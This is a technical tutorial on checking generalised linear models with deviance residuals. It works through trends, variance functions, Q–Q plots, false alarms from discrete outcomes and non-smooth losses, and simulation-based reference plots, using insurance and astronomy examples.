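An analyst should check deviance residuals first for trends, then for changes in spread, and then for their overall shape. A trend suggests that the model predicts the wrong mean, and a change in spread suggests the wrong variance function V(μ). A bent Q–Q plot suggests that the skewness or tails of the outcomes differ from what the loss implies. Dunn and Smyth rank the assumptions of a generalised linear model in the same order, treating those about the mean as the most basic, then those about the variance, then those about the full distribution.

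The order also prevents misreadings. Errors in the predicted means become part of the residuals and change their spread and shape. If the variance function is wrong, the residuals are a mixture of widely and narrowly scattered values, which has heavy tails even when each part is normal. For example, if half the residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.7% of the mixture lies more than three of its standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. A Q–Q plot pools all the residuals, so either error can bend it.

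### Trends: is the mean right?

The first plot shows the deviance residuals against the fitted values. Plotting them against each predictor, including candidates left out of the model, helps to locate a problem. If the mean is right, the points form a band with no clear trend, centred slightly below zero when the outcomes are right-skewed. When the model uses its distribution's default ("canonical") link function, the raw residuals sum to zero but the deviance residuals generally do not, although *Model diagnostics*, a section of an online statistics textbook, states that they do. For example, Poisson counts of 0 and 2 with a fitted mean of 1 have deviance residuals of −1.41 and 0.88.

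A curve in the band suggests that a predictor needs a transformation or an extra term, or that the link function is wrong. In one plot in the monograph by Goldburd and colleagues, the residuals lie mostly below zero at the lowest and highest predictions and above zero in part of the middle, so the model overpredicts at both ends. In another example, a similar pattern disappears once the model includes a hinge function, which lets a predictor's slope change at a chosen point.

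Insurance data sets often have so many records that the individual residuals form a dense cloud in which even gross errors are hard to see. Goldburd and colleagues therefore sort the records by predicted value, divide them into 100 bins and plot the average working residual in each bin. In a model with a logarithmic link, working residuals are the relative errors (y − μ)/μ. They average about zero in every bin if the mean is right, whereas deviance residuals average below zero even then. Predictions of cost also tend to crowd together at the low end of the horizontal axis. Dunn and Smyth spread them out by plotting residuals against √μ for the Poisson, ln μ for the gamma and 1/√μ for the inverse Gaussian. The last of these scales puts the highest predictions on the left.

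Their example of 31 cherry trees shows how a wrong mean can look like a wrong distribution. They predict the volume of timber from a tree's girth and height, assuming a gamma distribution. With R's default link, which makes 1/μ a linear function of the predictors, the residuals have clear trends, and one standardised residual is close to −4, which looks like an outlier or a sign of a long left tail. When they instead make the logarithm of the mean a linear function of the logarithms of girth and height, the trends largely disappear and no standardised residual exceeds 2.2 in size. Both models use the same gamma loss, but the better one makes volume roughly proportional to height times the square of girth, as expected from geometry.

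A flat band of residuals is weaker evidence when the model is very flexible, because such a model can fit the noise in its training data and remove patterns that would reappear in new data.

### Spread: is the variance function right?

Once the trends are gone, the plot against fitted values can be used to check the spread. A fan that opens towards high predictions suggests that the scatter grows faster with the mean than the loss implies. A fan that closes suggests that it grows more slowly. If the true variance is proportional to μ^q and the loss has Tweedie power p, then

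standard deviation of the residuals ∝ μ^((q−p)/2), approximately.

We can roughly estimate the right power, q, by dividing the predictions into bins and plotting the log of the residuals' standard deviation in each bin against the log of the average prediction. The slope is about (q − p)/2, so q is about p plus twice the slope. For example, if the residuals from a squared-error fit (p = 0) spread out in proportion to the prediction, the slope is 1 and q is 2, the power in the gamma distribution's variance function.

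Computing the standard deviations is safer than judging the spread from the outline of the cloud, because the outline also depends on the number of points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.2, and the largest of 20 is about 1.9. A crowded part of the plot therefore looks wider than a sparse part even when the spread is the same.

Missing weights can also produce a fan. Some insurance records are averages over many exposures (units of insured risk, such as a car insured for a year), and these vary less than averages over a few. When Goldburd and colleagues plot residuals from a model that ignores this, the scatter narrows as exposure increases. Weighting each record by its exposure removes the fan without changing the assumed distribution.

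### Shape: is the distribution right?

The final plots are a histogram of the residuals and a Q–Q plot, here with the residuals on the vertical axis. Only the straightness of the Q–Q plot matters for judging the shape of the residuals' distribution, not its height or slope. *Model diagnostics* notes that even with normal residuals, the points at the two ends usually stray a little from the line.

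| Pattern | What it suggests about the loss | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Trend or curve against fitted values or a predictor | Nothing yet, since the mean needs fixing first | Missing predictor, missing curve, wrong link |
| Fan opening towards high predictions | V(μ) rises too slowly | Missing weights or a missing predictor |
| Q–Q plot bending upward, both ends above the line | Outcomes more right-skewed than the loss implies | A small group with a much higher mean |
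| Q–Q plot bending downward, both ends below the line | The loss overcorrects for skewness | A small group with a much lower mean |
| S-shaped Q–Q plot, left end below the line and right end above | Tails heavier than the loss implies | Wrong mean, unequal spread, pooled groups |

Dunn and Smyth deliberately fit a poor model whose residuals form an S-shape on the Q–Q plot. They predict the lung capacity of 654 people by squared error, using height, sex and smoking status, with a straight-line effect of height. The standardised residuals range from −3.9 to 4.9, whereas the largest of 654 normal draws would typically be a little above 3. Earlier plots show a curve in the residuals against height and a fan against the fitted values, but the Q–Q plot alone might lead a reader to choose a loss that assumes heavier tails, such as absolute error. Dunn and Smyth instead propose modelling the logarithm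 of lung capacity, which is linearly related to height.

The Shapiro–Wilk test (1965) measures how straight the Q–Q plot is. Its statistic W is roughly the squared correlation between the sorted residuals and the normal quantiles, so a perfectly straight plot has a W of about 1. The test rejects normality when the p-value, the probability of a W at least as low as the one observed if the residuals were normal, is small. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, applied it to four simulated sets of residuals. It rejected the set with skewed errors, as it should, but it also rejected a set from a model with a missing curve (p = 0.039) and a set with unequal spread (p < 0.001). A low W therefore identifies the fault no better than a bent Q–Q plot does.

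The result also depends on the sample size. W varies less by chance in larger samples, so a large sample can fail the test because of a departure from normality too small to matter. With enough claims, the test rejects even the residuals from a correct gamma loss, which are only approximately normal. R's built-in version accepts no more than 5,000 values.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to compare such tests with human judgement. They showed 443 people sets of 20 residual plots from linear regressions. In each set used for the comparison, 19 plots were simulated from a correct model and one came from a model with a missing curve or unequal spread, and participants chose the plots that looked most different. In the main comparison, a standard test for missing curves rejected 69% of the models that had one, while the participants' choices led to rejection of 32%. For unequal spread,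 the figures were 76% and 56%. They conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive. But all the models tested in this comparison were wrong, so the tests' extra rejections were correct. Whether a fault that people cannot see is worth fixing depends on what the forecast is for.

### Counts of star clusters

In astronomy, Eadie, Harris and Springford (2021), in *Clearing the hurdle*, used deviance residuals as part of their case against a Poisson model. They studied globular clusters, which are dense groups of old stars, in 232 galaxies. The model predicts the number of clusters from the mass of the galaxy's stars, measured in solar masses:

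ln(mean count) = −7.47 + 1.21 log₁₀(mass).

For a galaxy of 10¹⁰ solar masses, this gives about 102 clusters.

The residuals are much larger for the heaviest galaxies, which suggests overdispersion. A separate test of the Poisson assumption supported this, with an estimated variance of about 44 times the mean and a p-value of 0.04. For a predicted count of 102, the standard deviation would be about 67, compared with 10 under a Poisson distribution. But the test measures scatter around the fitted curve, so any error in the curve inflates the estimate.

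The plot also has a long run of negative residuals between about 10⁵ and 10⁸ solar masses, where galaxies have fewer clusters than the model predicts. Part of this run would occur even if the model were correct. At 10⁵ solar masses the predicted mean is 0.24, so nearly 80% of galaxies should have no clusters, and every count of zero gives a negative residual. The evidence against the model is stronger for somewhat heavier galaxies. A logistic regression that Eadie and colleagues fitted to the same galaxies implies that half of those with about 10^6.8 solar masses have no clusters. The Poisson model predicts a mean of 2.1 at that mass, which would leave only 12% without any. Data they simulated from the fitted Poisson model also looked quite different from the real counts.

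The excess of zeros could mean that the predicted mean is too high for small galaxies, or that the counts include more zeros than a Poisson distribution with the same mean would produce. The residuals alone are not enough to tell which. The paper's preferred model changes both the outcome and the distribution. It predicts the total mass of a galaxy's clusters instead of their number, and it models separately whether a galaxy has any clusters.

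### Claim costs: gamma or inverse Gaussian?

Goldburd and colleagues use the shape of the residuals to choose between two losses. They fit a gamma model to claim severity (the cost per claim) and plot a histogram and a Q–Q plot of the deviance residuals. The histogram is right-skewed compared with the best-fitting normal curve. On the Q–Q plot, the points at both ends lie above the line, and those on the far right are well above it. They infer that the data are more skewed than a gamma distribution and refit the model with an inverse Gaussian. The new histogram is closer to the normal curve and the new Q–Q plot is straighter, so they conclude that the inverse Gaussian model fits better.

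The example matters because the monograph is part of actuaries' training. It is on the syllabus for the Casualty Actuarial Society's Exam 8, according to the publisher's page for the current revision, *CAS Monograph No. 5* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2025). The society's *Errata Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (2026) corrects several passages, including the count of parameters in a significance test, but not this example.

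The plots are good evidence that the gamma residuals are too skewed. The conclusion about the better model goes beyond this evidence, because replacing the gamma with the inverse Gaussian both increases the assumed skewness and changes the variance function from μ² to μ³. The monograph lists constant variance among the properties of good deviance residuals, but the example includes no plot of their spread.

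### A lognormal counterexample

A case with a known answer can test the inference. Suppose that claim costs are lognormal and that the logarithm of the cost has a standard deviation of 0.8 at every prediction. Suppose also that the model predicts every mean μ correctly. If Z is a standard normal variable, the cost is

y = μ exp(0.8Z − 0.32),

where subtracting 0.32, half the square of 0.8, makes the mean equal to μ. The standard deviation is 0.95 times the mean at every prediction. The variance is therefore proportional to μ², as the gamma loss implies.

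Each value of Z gives one outcome, and so one residual under each loss. Since the residual rises with Z, the table below contains points on the Q–Q plot. It shows the inverse Gaussian residuals multiplied by √μ so that the values apply to any prediction.

| Normal quantile | Gamma residual | Inverse Gaussian residual × √μ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.46 | −2.23 |
| −1 | −0.94 | −1.18 |
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
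| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

If a residual plot were straight, equal steps in the normal quantile would give equal steps in the residual. The gamma steps grow from 0.52 to 1.10, so the gamma plot bends upward. The inverse Gaussian steps are all between 0.81 and 1.05, so that plot is nearly straight. This is because the inverse Gaussian residual is close to a rescaled logarithm of the outcome, and that logarithm is exactly normal here.

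These are the same patterns as in the monograph, and an analyst who followed its reasoning would choose the inverse Gaussian. That would replace a correct variance function with a wrong one and give too little weight to claims with high predictions. The gamma is not the true distribution either, and its skewness is further from that of the data. The lognormal costs have a skewness of 3.7, compared with 1.9 for a gamma and 2.8 for an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

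A plot of the spread against the prediction shows the problem. The root-mean-square gamma residual is 0.80 at every prediction. The root-mean-square inverse Gaussian residual is 0.95/√μ, which is 0.042 at a prediction of 500 and 0.0042 at a prediction of 50,000. The inverse Gaussian spread therefore falls by a factor of ten as the predictions rise by a factor of a hundred, which is a slope of −1/2 on logarithmic scales. Since the inverse Gaussian has p = 3, the rule for estimating the power gives q = 3 − 1 = 2, the correct value.

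The Q–Q plot can also show some sign of the problem if the predictions vary enough. With half of the predictions at 500 and half at 50,000, the inverse Gaussian residuals are a mixture of two groups, one with ten times the spread of the other. This is about the same mixture as in the example at the start of the section, and its heavy tails would give the Q–Q plot an S-shape. But if the predictions are 500 and 1,000, the spreads differ by a factor of only 1.4. If the residuals in each group were exactly normal, about 0.5% of the mixture would lie beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a single normal distribution, and few analysts would notice that difference on a plot.

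The counterexample does not show that the monograph chose the wrong model. The claims it models may well have a variance close to μ³, and the straight Q–Q plot is some evidence for this if the predictions cover a wide range. But lognormal claims whose predictions are close together could produce the same two plots, so the plot of spread is needed to choose between the variance functions.

### Missing predictors

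A missing predictor can produce the same upward bend as a wrong loss. Suppose that one claim in ten involves surgery, and that the mean cost is 2,800 for these claims and 800 for the rest. Within each group, costs follow a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean. A model with no information about surgery can at best predict the overall mean of 1,000 for every claim.

A gamma loss is exactly right once the model includes surgery, but the residuals from a model without it would suggest otherwise. The pooled costs have a standard deviation of 0.84 times their mean and a skewness of 3.2. With the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, a gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.7 and an inverse Gaussian has 2.5. The gamma residuals would therefore bend upward, and the costs would seem to follow a distribution even more skewed than the inverse Gaussian.

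If a record of surgery exists, plotting the residuals against it will reveal the difference, since most of the residuals for surgical claims will be large and positive. If no such record is available at the time of the forecast, the effect of surgery is part of the random component. The claims then follow the skewed mixture, given what the forecaster knows, and switching to a more skewed loss may be reasonable. Whether the mean or the loss is at fault can therefore depend on which predictors are available.

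Groups with the same mean but different scatter cause a similar problem. Dunn and Smyth note, for instance, that measurements on diseased patients often vary more than those on healthy ones. If the measurements in each group are normally distributed, the pooled residuals have heavy tails and the Q–Q plot is S-shaped, even though a normal distribution with a separate variance for each group would fit. The plot against fitted values does not show this when both groups have the same fitted values, so the analyst has to compare the residuals' spread between groups.

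### Dependence over time

A Q–Q plot cannot show dependence over time, because sorting the residuals discards their order. The plot can be straight even if each day's residual tends to resemble the previous day's.

Dunn and Smyth call independence the most important assumption and advise checking it before the others where the data allow. Often the only guide is how the data were collected, for example whether several measurements come from the same person. For data in time order, they plot each residual against the one before it. A rising cloud of points indicates positive dependence and a falling one negative dependence. *Model diagnostics* recommends plotting the residuals in time order as well. In that plot, long runs on one side of zero indicate positive dependence, and regular alternation between positive and negative residuals indicates negative dependence.

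Dependence reduces the information in the data, though it does not make the loss wrong for a single outcome. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further step, the average of a long series has three times the variance it would have under independence. An analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the estimated mean. A short, strongly dependent series can also have a skewed or two-peaked histogram just because it spent much of its time at one level, even if its long-run distribution is normal.

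### Small samples

With few observations, several losses can pass every check. Dunn and Smyth point out that normality matters most for significance tests in small samples, where it is also hardest to assess.

The lognormal example gives an idea of the numbers. At a single prediction, W approaches 0.965 for the gamma residuals and 0.994 for the inverse Gaussian residuals as the sample grows. The test's threshold at the 5% level rises with the sample size:

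| Sample size | Test rejects if W is below | Usual result for gamma residuals | Usual result for inverse Gaussian residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.905 | Pass | Pass |
| 100 | 0.975 | Fail | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | Fail | Fail |

With 20 claims, the test usually cannot distinguish the losses. With 100, it usually favours the inverse Gaussian, which has the wrong variance function. With 1,000, it rejects both, although the inverse Gaussian Q–Q plot still looks nearly straight. The test does not favour the gamma at any sample size, because all the claims have the same prediction, so the residuals contain no information about how the variance changes with the mean.

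## Correct losses whose residuals are not normal

With some losses, deviance residuals are far from normal even when the loss matches the data and every prediction is right. This happens when outcomes can take only a few values, such as small counts or yes-or-no events. It also happens with continuous outcomes when the loss has a sharp corner or is too flat at its minimum. A normality check then gives false alarms, which become more likely with more data.

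### Small counts

Suppose a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, and a model correctly predicts 0.5. Each possible count then has a single deviance residual:

| Count | Probability | Deviance residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 2.40 |
| 4 or more | 0.002 | 3.10 or more |

Every residual is either −1 or at least 0.62, whereas a standard normal variable falls between those values 57% of the time. The squared residuals average 1.007, almost exactly the standard normal value of 1, so they would pass a check of their overall size. But the Shapiro–Wilk test would usually reject this correct model with only 20 counts, because its statistic W approaches 0.71 as the sample grows, well below the rejection threshold of 0.905 for 20 observations.

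When the predictions vary, the residuals for each count lie on a separate curve in the plot of residuals against fitted values. The curve for zeros is −√(2μ), which falls from −0.45 at a prediction of 0.1 to −2 at a prediction of 2. Over the same range, the residual for a count of one falls from 1.67 to −0.78. The curves are roughly parallel, with empty bands between them. The average residual of a correct model stays between about −0.27 and −0.15 over this range, because high counts become more common as the prediction rises, but the downward slope of the curves can look like a trend. Feng, Sadeghpour and Li (2019), in *Randomized Predictive P-values*, simulated 1,000 Poisson counts and saw a clear non-linear pattern in the deviance residuals even from the true model.

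### How often the check rejects a correct model

Feng, Li and Sadeghpour later used larger simulations to compare Pearson residuals, deviance residuals, randomised quantile residuals and a mid-point version of these (*A comparison of residual diagnosis tools for diagnosing regression models*, 2020). Randomised quantile residuals turn the probability of an outcome no larger than the observed one into a normal quantile, with random jitter for discrete outcomes. The mid-point version omits the jitter.

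Their example has 1,000 Poisson counts. The logarithm of the mean is −1 + 2 sin(2x), so the means range from 0.05 to 2.7. They fitted the true model and a wrong one that replaces the sine wave with a straight line. Each cell below gives the value for the true model, then for the wrong one.

| | Pearson | Deviance | Mid-point quantile | Randomised quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.003 / −0.002 | −0.213 / −0.336 | 0.072 / −0.014 | 0.003 / −0.067 |
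| Variance | 1.012 / 1.993 | 0.809 / 1.592 | 0.597 / 1.154 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Skewness | 1.828 / 1.990 | 0.646 / 1.171 | 0.756 / 1.400 | −0.015 / 0.744 |
| Excess kurtosis | 4.609 / 4.162 | 0.572 / 0.630 | 1.060 / 1.464 | 0.205 / 0.499 |
| Shapiro–Wilk p-value | <0.001 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.684 / <0.001 |

(Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails and is zero for a normal distribution. The randomised quantile residuals have a variance of exactly 1 because the researchers standardised them.)

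Omitting the curve from the model doubles the variance of the deviance residuals and nearly doubles their skewness. But the test rejects normality under both models, because even the true model's residuals are not normal. An analyst who saw only one model could not know that a correct model produces a skewness of 0.646 here.

In their main study, Feng and colleagues generated 5,000 data sets per scenario, with sample sizes from 20 to 1,000, and applied the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level. A good check should reject the true model in about 5% of data sets.

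| True model | False rejections with deviance residuals |
|---|---|
| Negative binomial (an overdispersed count distribution) with a curved mean | Rate approaches 100% as the sample grows |
| Negative binomial with a log-linear mean | Rate exceeds 5% as the sample grows |
| Poisson with 10%, 30% or 50% extra zeros | Rate extremely high in almost every setting |

With randomised quantile residuals, the rate stayed close to 5% throughout. The deviance residuals also rejected wrong models very often, but this doesn't make them a good check, because they rejected correct models too.

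The choice of zero point for the deviance is a further problem for the model with extra zeros, in which an outcome is automatically zero with probability π and otherwise follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Feng and colleagues used an ordinary Poisson distribution with mean y as the saturated model, which sets the zero point. That distribution gives a positive count a higher probability than the fitted model ever can, because part of the fitted model's probability goes to the extra zeros. With π = 0.3, every positive count therefore has a unit deviance of at least −2 ln 0.7 = 0.71, and a residual of at least 0.84 in size, even when the count equals λ. If λ is large, the extra zeros all have residuals of about −1.55. The residuals of a correct model then form two separate groups with nothing near zero. According to the 2019 preprint, the choice of saturated model can be ambiguous outside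 the exponential family.

Real data can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues modelled the number of emergency department visits by 4,406 older Americans, over 81% of whom had none. The deviance residuals had a skewness of 2.18 under a Poisson model and 1.98 under a negative binomial model, and the test rejected both models. With randomised quantile residuals, the test rejected only the Poisson model, and the average p-value for the negative binomial model was 0.45.

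### Exact zeros and aggregation

A Tweedie model of yearly insurance claims, with a power between 1 and 2, combines exact zeros with continuous positive amounts. If λ is the expected number of claims, the probability of a zero is exp(−λ), and the scaled residual at zero is −√(2λ), the same as for a Poisson count with mean λ. If all the policies have the same prediction and 90% have no claims, λ is 0.105 and the residual for each of those policies is −0.46. On a Q–Q plot these residuals form a long flat line, and the other 10% rise above it.

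Goldburd and colleagues explain that deviance residuals adjust for the shape of a distribution but not for its discreteness. They add that the residuals become more useful when each record combines many risks, because the outcome can then take many more values.

In the Poisson example, the sum of 50 independent counts with mean 0.5 is a Poisson count with mean 25. Near the prediction, neighbouring residuals are 0.2 apart, compared with 1.62 between the residuals for zero and one in the original data. W approaches about 0.997, so 100 such sums would usually pass the test. In the insurance example, a group of 50 policies would have no claims only 0.5% of the time. In the simulations in *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019), all the kinds of residual compared behave similarly and well for correct Poisson models with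 a large mean.

Combining records with the same predictors leaves the fitted coefficients of a Poisson model unchanged, but it hides any fault that varies within a group. For example, if half the policies in every group have twice the claim rate of the other half, the group totals do not show the difference.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Binary outcomes are the most discrete of all. Logistic regression predicts the probability p of a "yes". A perfect prediction gives the observed outcome a probability of 1 and so has a loss of zero, which makes the deviance residual

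√(−2 ln p) for a yes, and −√(−2 ln(1 − p)) for a no.

A plot against fitted values therefore shows two curves, whether or not the model is correct. The rule of thumb that a residual above 2 may point to lack of fit also works badly. A residual exceeds 2 whenever a yes occurs with a predicted probability below exp(−2), or 13.5%. Among cases with a correct prediction of 10%, one in ten will be a yes and have a residual of 2.15.

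The total deviance is even less informative. With one term for each observation, it is

D = −2 Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] = −2 Σ [y ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(1 − p)].

Logistic regression makes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a weighted sum of the predictors. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights so that Σ (y − p)x = 0 for every predictor x, including the constant. The same equation must then hold for any weighted sum of the predictors, so Σ (y − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0. Replacing y with p in the formula for D therefore changes nothing:

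D = −2 Σ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The outcomes affect the deviance only through the fitted probabilities, so once those are known, the deviance contains no information about how well the outcomes agree with them. *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* (Tygert and Ward, 2013) gives an equivalent formula and credits it to McCullagh and Nelder's 1989 textbook.

A model with no predictors gives every case the same probability. For 100 cases, the usual test compares the model's deviance with a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, which has a 5% threshold of 123.2.

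| Number of yes outcomes | Fitted probability | Deviance | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.0 | Pass |
| 30 | 0.3 | 122.2 | Pass |
| 50 | 0.5 | 138.6 | Reject |

The deviance test rejects the model when there are 50 yes outcomes, even if they occurred at random, and accepts it when there are 10, even if they all happened to the ten oldest people. In simulations with continuous predictors and 10,000 data sets per scenario, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026, *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*) also found that the test sometimes rejected correct models far too often and at other times had almost no power to detect wrong ones.

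A more accurate reference distribution would not fix the deviance test. Tygert and Ward took 39 yes-or-no observations that Finney had published in 1947 and fitted a model that ignored both predictors. They calculated p-values by simulation, without assuming a chi-squared distribution, and the deviance still gave a p-value of 0.248, too high to reject the model. A test that added up the raw residuals in order of the probabilities from a model with both predictors gave a p-value of 0.0000003.

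Durham University's *Deviance*, a chapter of online lecture notes, explains why the chi-squared approximation fails. The theorem behind it requires a fixed number of parameters, but the saturated model gains one with every observation. The notes make an exception for the Poisson, but this is justified only when the means are large. The approximation requires an expected unit deviance of 1, but for a correct Poisson model the value is 0.47 at a mean of 0.1 and peaks at about 1.16 at a mean near 1.4. In the notes' example, a model of 168 monthly counts of US polio cases has a deviance of 289, against a threshold of 193. The model is still rejected after allowing for this error, because even 168 terms averaging 1.16 would total only 195.

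Grouping also helps here, as long as the cases in each group have identical predictors. The outcome becomes the number of yes answers in the group, and the saturated model has one parameter per group. Allison (2014), in *Measures of Fit for Logistic Regression*, considers the deviance reliable when every group has at least five expected events and five expected non-events. He models whether 753 married women were in the labour force, using only whether they lived in a city and how many young children they had. These predictors form eight groups, and the deviance is 4.11 with 5 degrees of freedom (p = 0.53), so there is no sign of a missing interaction or nonlinear effect. Adding a continuous predictor such as age would split the women into groups too small for this check.

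### Absolute error

Discreteness is not the only cause of false alarms. Suppose that a loss ρ(e) depends only on the error e = y − μ and is zero when e = 0. Suppose also that it matches the data, so that the errors have density C exp(−ρ(e)) for some constant C. The deviance residual r then satisfies r²/2 = ρ(e), and differentiating gives r dr/de = ρ′(e). Dividing the density of e by dr/de gives

density of r = C exp(−r²/2) × r/ρ′(e).

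For every loss of this kind, the exponential part is the same as a standard normal distribution's, so any departure from normality comes from the stretching factor, r/ρ′(e). For half the squared error, r and ρ′(e) both equal e, so the factor is 1 and the residuals are exactly normal.

For absolute error, ρ′(e) is 1 for positive errors and −1 for negative ones, so the factor is |r|. With Laplace data, for which C = ½, the density is

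½ |r| exp(−r²/2).

This density is zero at r = 0 and peaks at −1 and 1. The square root moves small errors away from zero. For example, an error of 0.01 becomes a residual of 0.14. Only 12% of the residuals lie within 0.5 of zero, compared with 38% for a standard normal variable, and the squared residuals average 2 instead of 1.

Normally distributed errors would also produce two humps under absolute error, so the humps are not evidence that the data follow a Laplace distribution. If the errors have density f, the residuals have density |r| f(e), where e = r²/2 for positive r and −r²/2 for negative r. This density is zero at r = 0 whenever f is finite at e = 0.

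Reducing the scatter does not bring the residuals closer to normal either, though it would with a gamma loss. Halving every error only divides every residual by √2, so the distribution of residuals still has two humps.

### Quantile and power losses

Forecasters use the quantile loss when they want a particular percentile. For the quantile τ, it charges τ per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ per unit when it is below. The matching distribution is a lopsided version of the Laplace, and its residuals have density

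τ |r| exp(−r²/2) below zero, and (1 − τ) |r| exp(−r²/2) above zero.

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the humps are again at −1 and 1, but the left one is nine times as high as the right. If the outcomes are continuous, a correct forecast has 90% of its residuals below zero, whatever the distribution of the data. Counting the negative residuals is therefore a useful check of the forecast, unlike comparing all the residuals with a bell curve.

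Absolute and squared error both belong to the family ρ(e) = |e|^k, for which

density of r ∝ |r|^(2/k − 1) exp(−r²/2).

The power of |r| drops out of the density only when k = 2. At r = 0, the density is zero if k is below 2 and infinite if k is above 2. The squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with 2/k degrees of freedom, and the kurtosis of r is 1 + k, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

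This can mislead an analyst about the tails. A fourth-power loss (k = 4) assumes errors with lighter tails than the normal. When the errors follow the distribution the loss assumes, the residuals have a kurtosis of 5, and their Q–Q plot has the S-shape that usually suggests tails heavier than the loss implies.

### Huber and Student-t losses

Two losses designed to limit the influence of outliers do much better. The Huber loss is e²/2 for errors up to a cut-off δ and grows linearly beyond it. Its matching distribution has a normal centre and Laplace tails. Up to the cut-off, r equals e and the stretching factor is 1. Beyond it, the factor is |r|/δ, so the tails of the residuals are heavier than those of a normal distribution.

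With δ = 1.345, a common choice, about 0.6% of the residuals are more than 3 from zero, compared with 0.27% for a standard normal variable and 2.4% for the errors. Much of the excess over the normal arises because the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.11 instead of 1. Their kurtosis is 3.02, so few analysts would see anything wrong on a Q–Q plot. A δ below 1 would bring back the humps at −1 and 1.

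The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, especially when its degrees of freedom ν are few. The corresponding loss is ½(ν + 1) ln(1 + e²/ν), so

r² = (ν + 1) ln(1 + e²/ν).

The stretching factor grows approximately in proportion to exp(3r²/(4(ν + 1))). Multiplying this by exp(−r²/2) gives another bell curve, with a variance of about (ν + 1)/(ν − ½). The residuals are therefore close to normal in shape but too widely spread. For ν = 4, their standard deviation is about 1.2, so a threshold of 2 should become about 2.4.

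The table below gives points on the right half of the Q–Q plot for four losses, each with data from its matching distribution. The left half is the mirror image.

| Normal quantile | Absolute error | Fourth power | Huber, δ = 1.345 | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 2.36 |
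| 3 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 3.27 | 3.52 |

The Student-t residuals rise by 1.16 to 1.19 for each unit of the normal quantile, so their plot is almost a straight line. The absolute-error residuals rise by 1.52 over the first unit from zero and by less than 1 over each of the next two, so their plot is steep in the middle and flatter at the ends.

### What the normal benchmark requires

For a continuous outcome, the loss should be smooth and have a positive second derivative at its minimum. It then resembles squared error for small misses, and the stretching factor near zero is close to 1/√ρ″(0), which is positive and finite. Absolute error doesn't meet this condition because its slope jumps at zero, and neither does the fourth power, because its second derivative there is zero. An analyst can check the condition from the loss formula before fitting a model.

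Further from the minimum, the loss can differ from squared error and still give a nearly straight Q–Q plot if the stretching factor mainly shifts or widens the bell curve. It mainly shifts the curve for the gamma loss and widens it for the Student-t loss.

For a discrete outcome to have approximately normal residuals, its possible values must also be close together relative to their scatter. Neighbouring Poisson counts near the prediction have residuals about 1/√μ apart, so there are five steps per standard deviation when the mean is 25 but only two when it is 4. The residuals have these gaps even if the loss formula is smooth, because the outcome takes only discrete values.

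## Checking residuals against the distribution the model implies

A fitted model that specifies a full distribution for each outcome also implies a distribution for its residuals. An analyst can calculate or simulate that distribution and compare the observed residuals with it, so a correct model no longer fails the check just because its residuals are not normal. Some methods keep the deviance residuals and replace the normal quantiles on the Q–Q plot with quantiles from the implied distribution. Others replace the deviance residuals with residuals that are normal whenever the model is correct.

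### Replacing the normal quantiles

*Quantile-quantile plot for deviance residuals in the generalized linear model* (García Ben and Yohai, 2004) proposed plotting the sorted deviance residuals against the quantiles they should have under the fitted model. For any value r, the model gives the probability that each observation's residual is at most r. Averaging these probabilities over all n observations gives the cumulative distribution of the pooled residuals. The plot uses this distribution's quantiles at (i − 0.5)/n, for i from 1 to n, in place of normal quantiles. If the model is correct, the points should lie close to a straight line even when the residuals are skewed or take only a few values.

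The calculation is slow. Each point on the cumulative distribution requires n probabilities, and an accurate result requires about n points, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Augustin, Sauleau and Wood (2012), in *On Quantile Quantile plots for Generalized linear models*, give two shortcuts. The first uses simulation:

1. Draw a new outcome for every observation from its fitted distribution.
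2. Compute the deviance residuals of these outcomes, using the original predictions.
3. Repeat both steps, say 100 times, and pool the simulated residuals.
4. Plot the sorted observed residuals against the pool's quantiles at (i − 0.5)/n.

The same simulations provide a reference band for each rank. For example, the 90% band for the tenth-smallest residual covers the middle 90% of the tenth-smallest residuals across the simulations.

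The second shortcut uses evenly spaced probabilities instead of random outcomes:

1. Assign the probabilities (i − 0.5)/n to the observations in random order.
2. Replace each outcome with the quantile of its fitted distribution at the assigned probability.
3. Compute the deviance residuals of these outcomes and sort them.
4. Repeat with about ten random orders and average the sorted residuals.

This is faster but gives no bands. With 50,000 observations, the original method took over 1,000 seconds and the second shortcut took 2. In simulations with up to 1,000 observations, the three methods gave practically indistinguishable plots.

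The bands are especially useful for counts. Suppose that 1,000 counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, as the model assumes. The expected number of zeros is 607, with a standard deviation of 15. If the data contain 630 zeros, 23 residuals of −1.00 are paired with reference quantiles of 0.62, so the plot visibly steps away from the line even though the model is correct.

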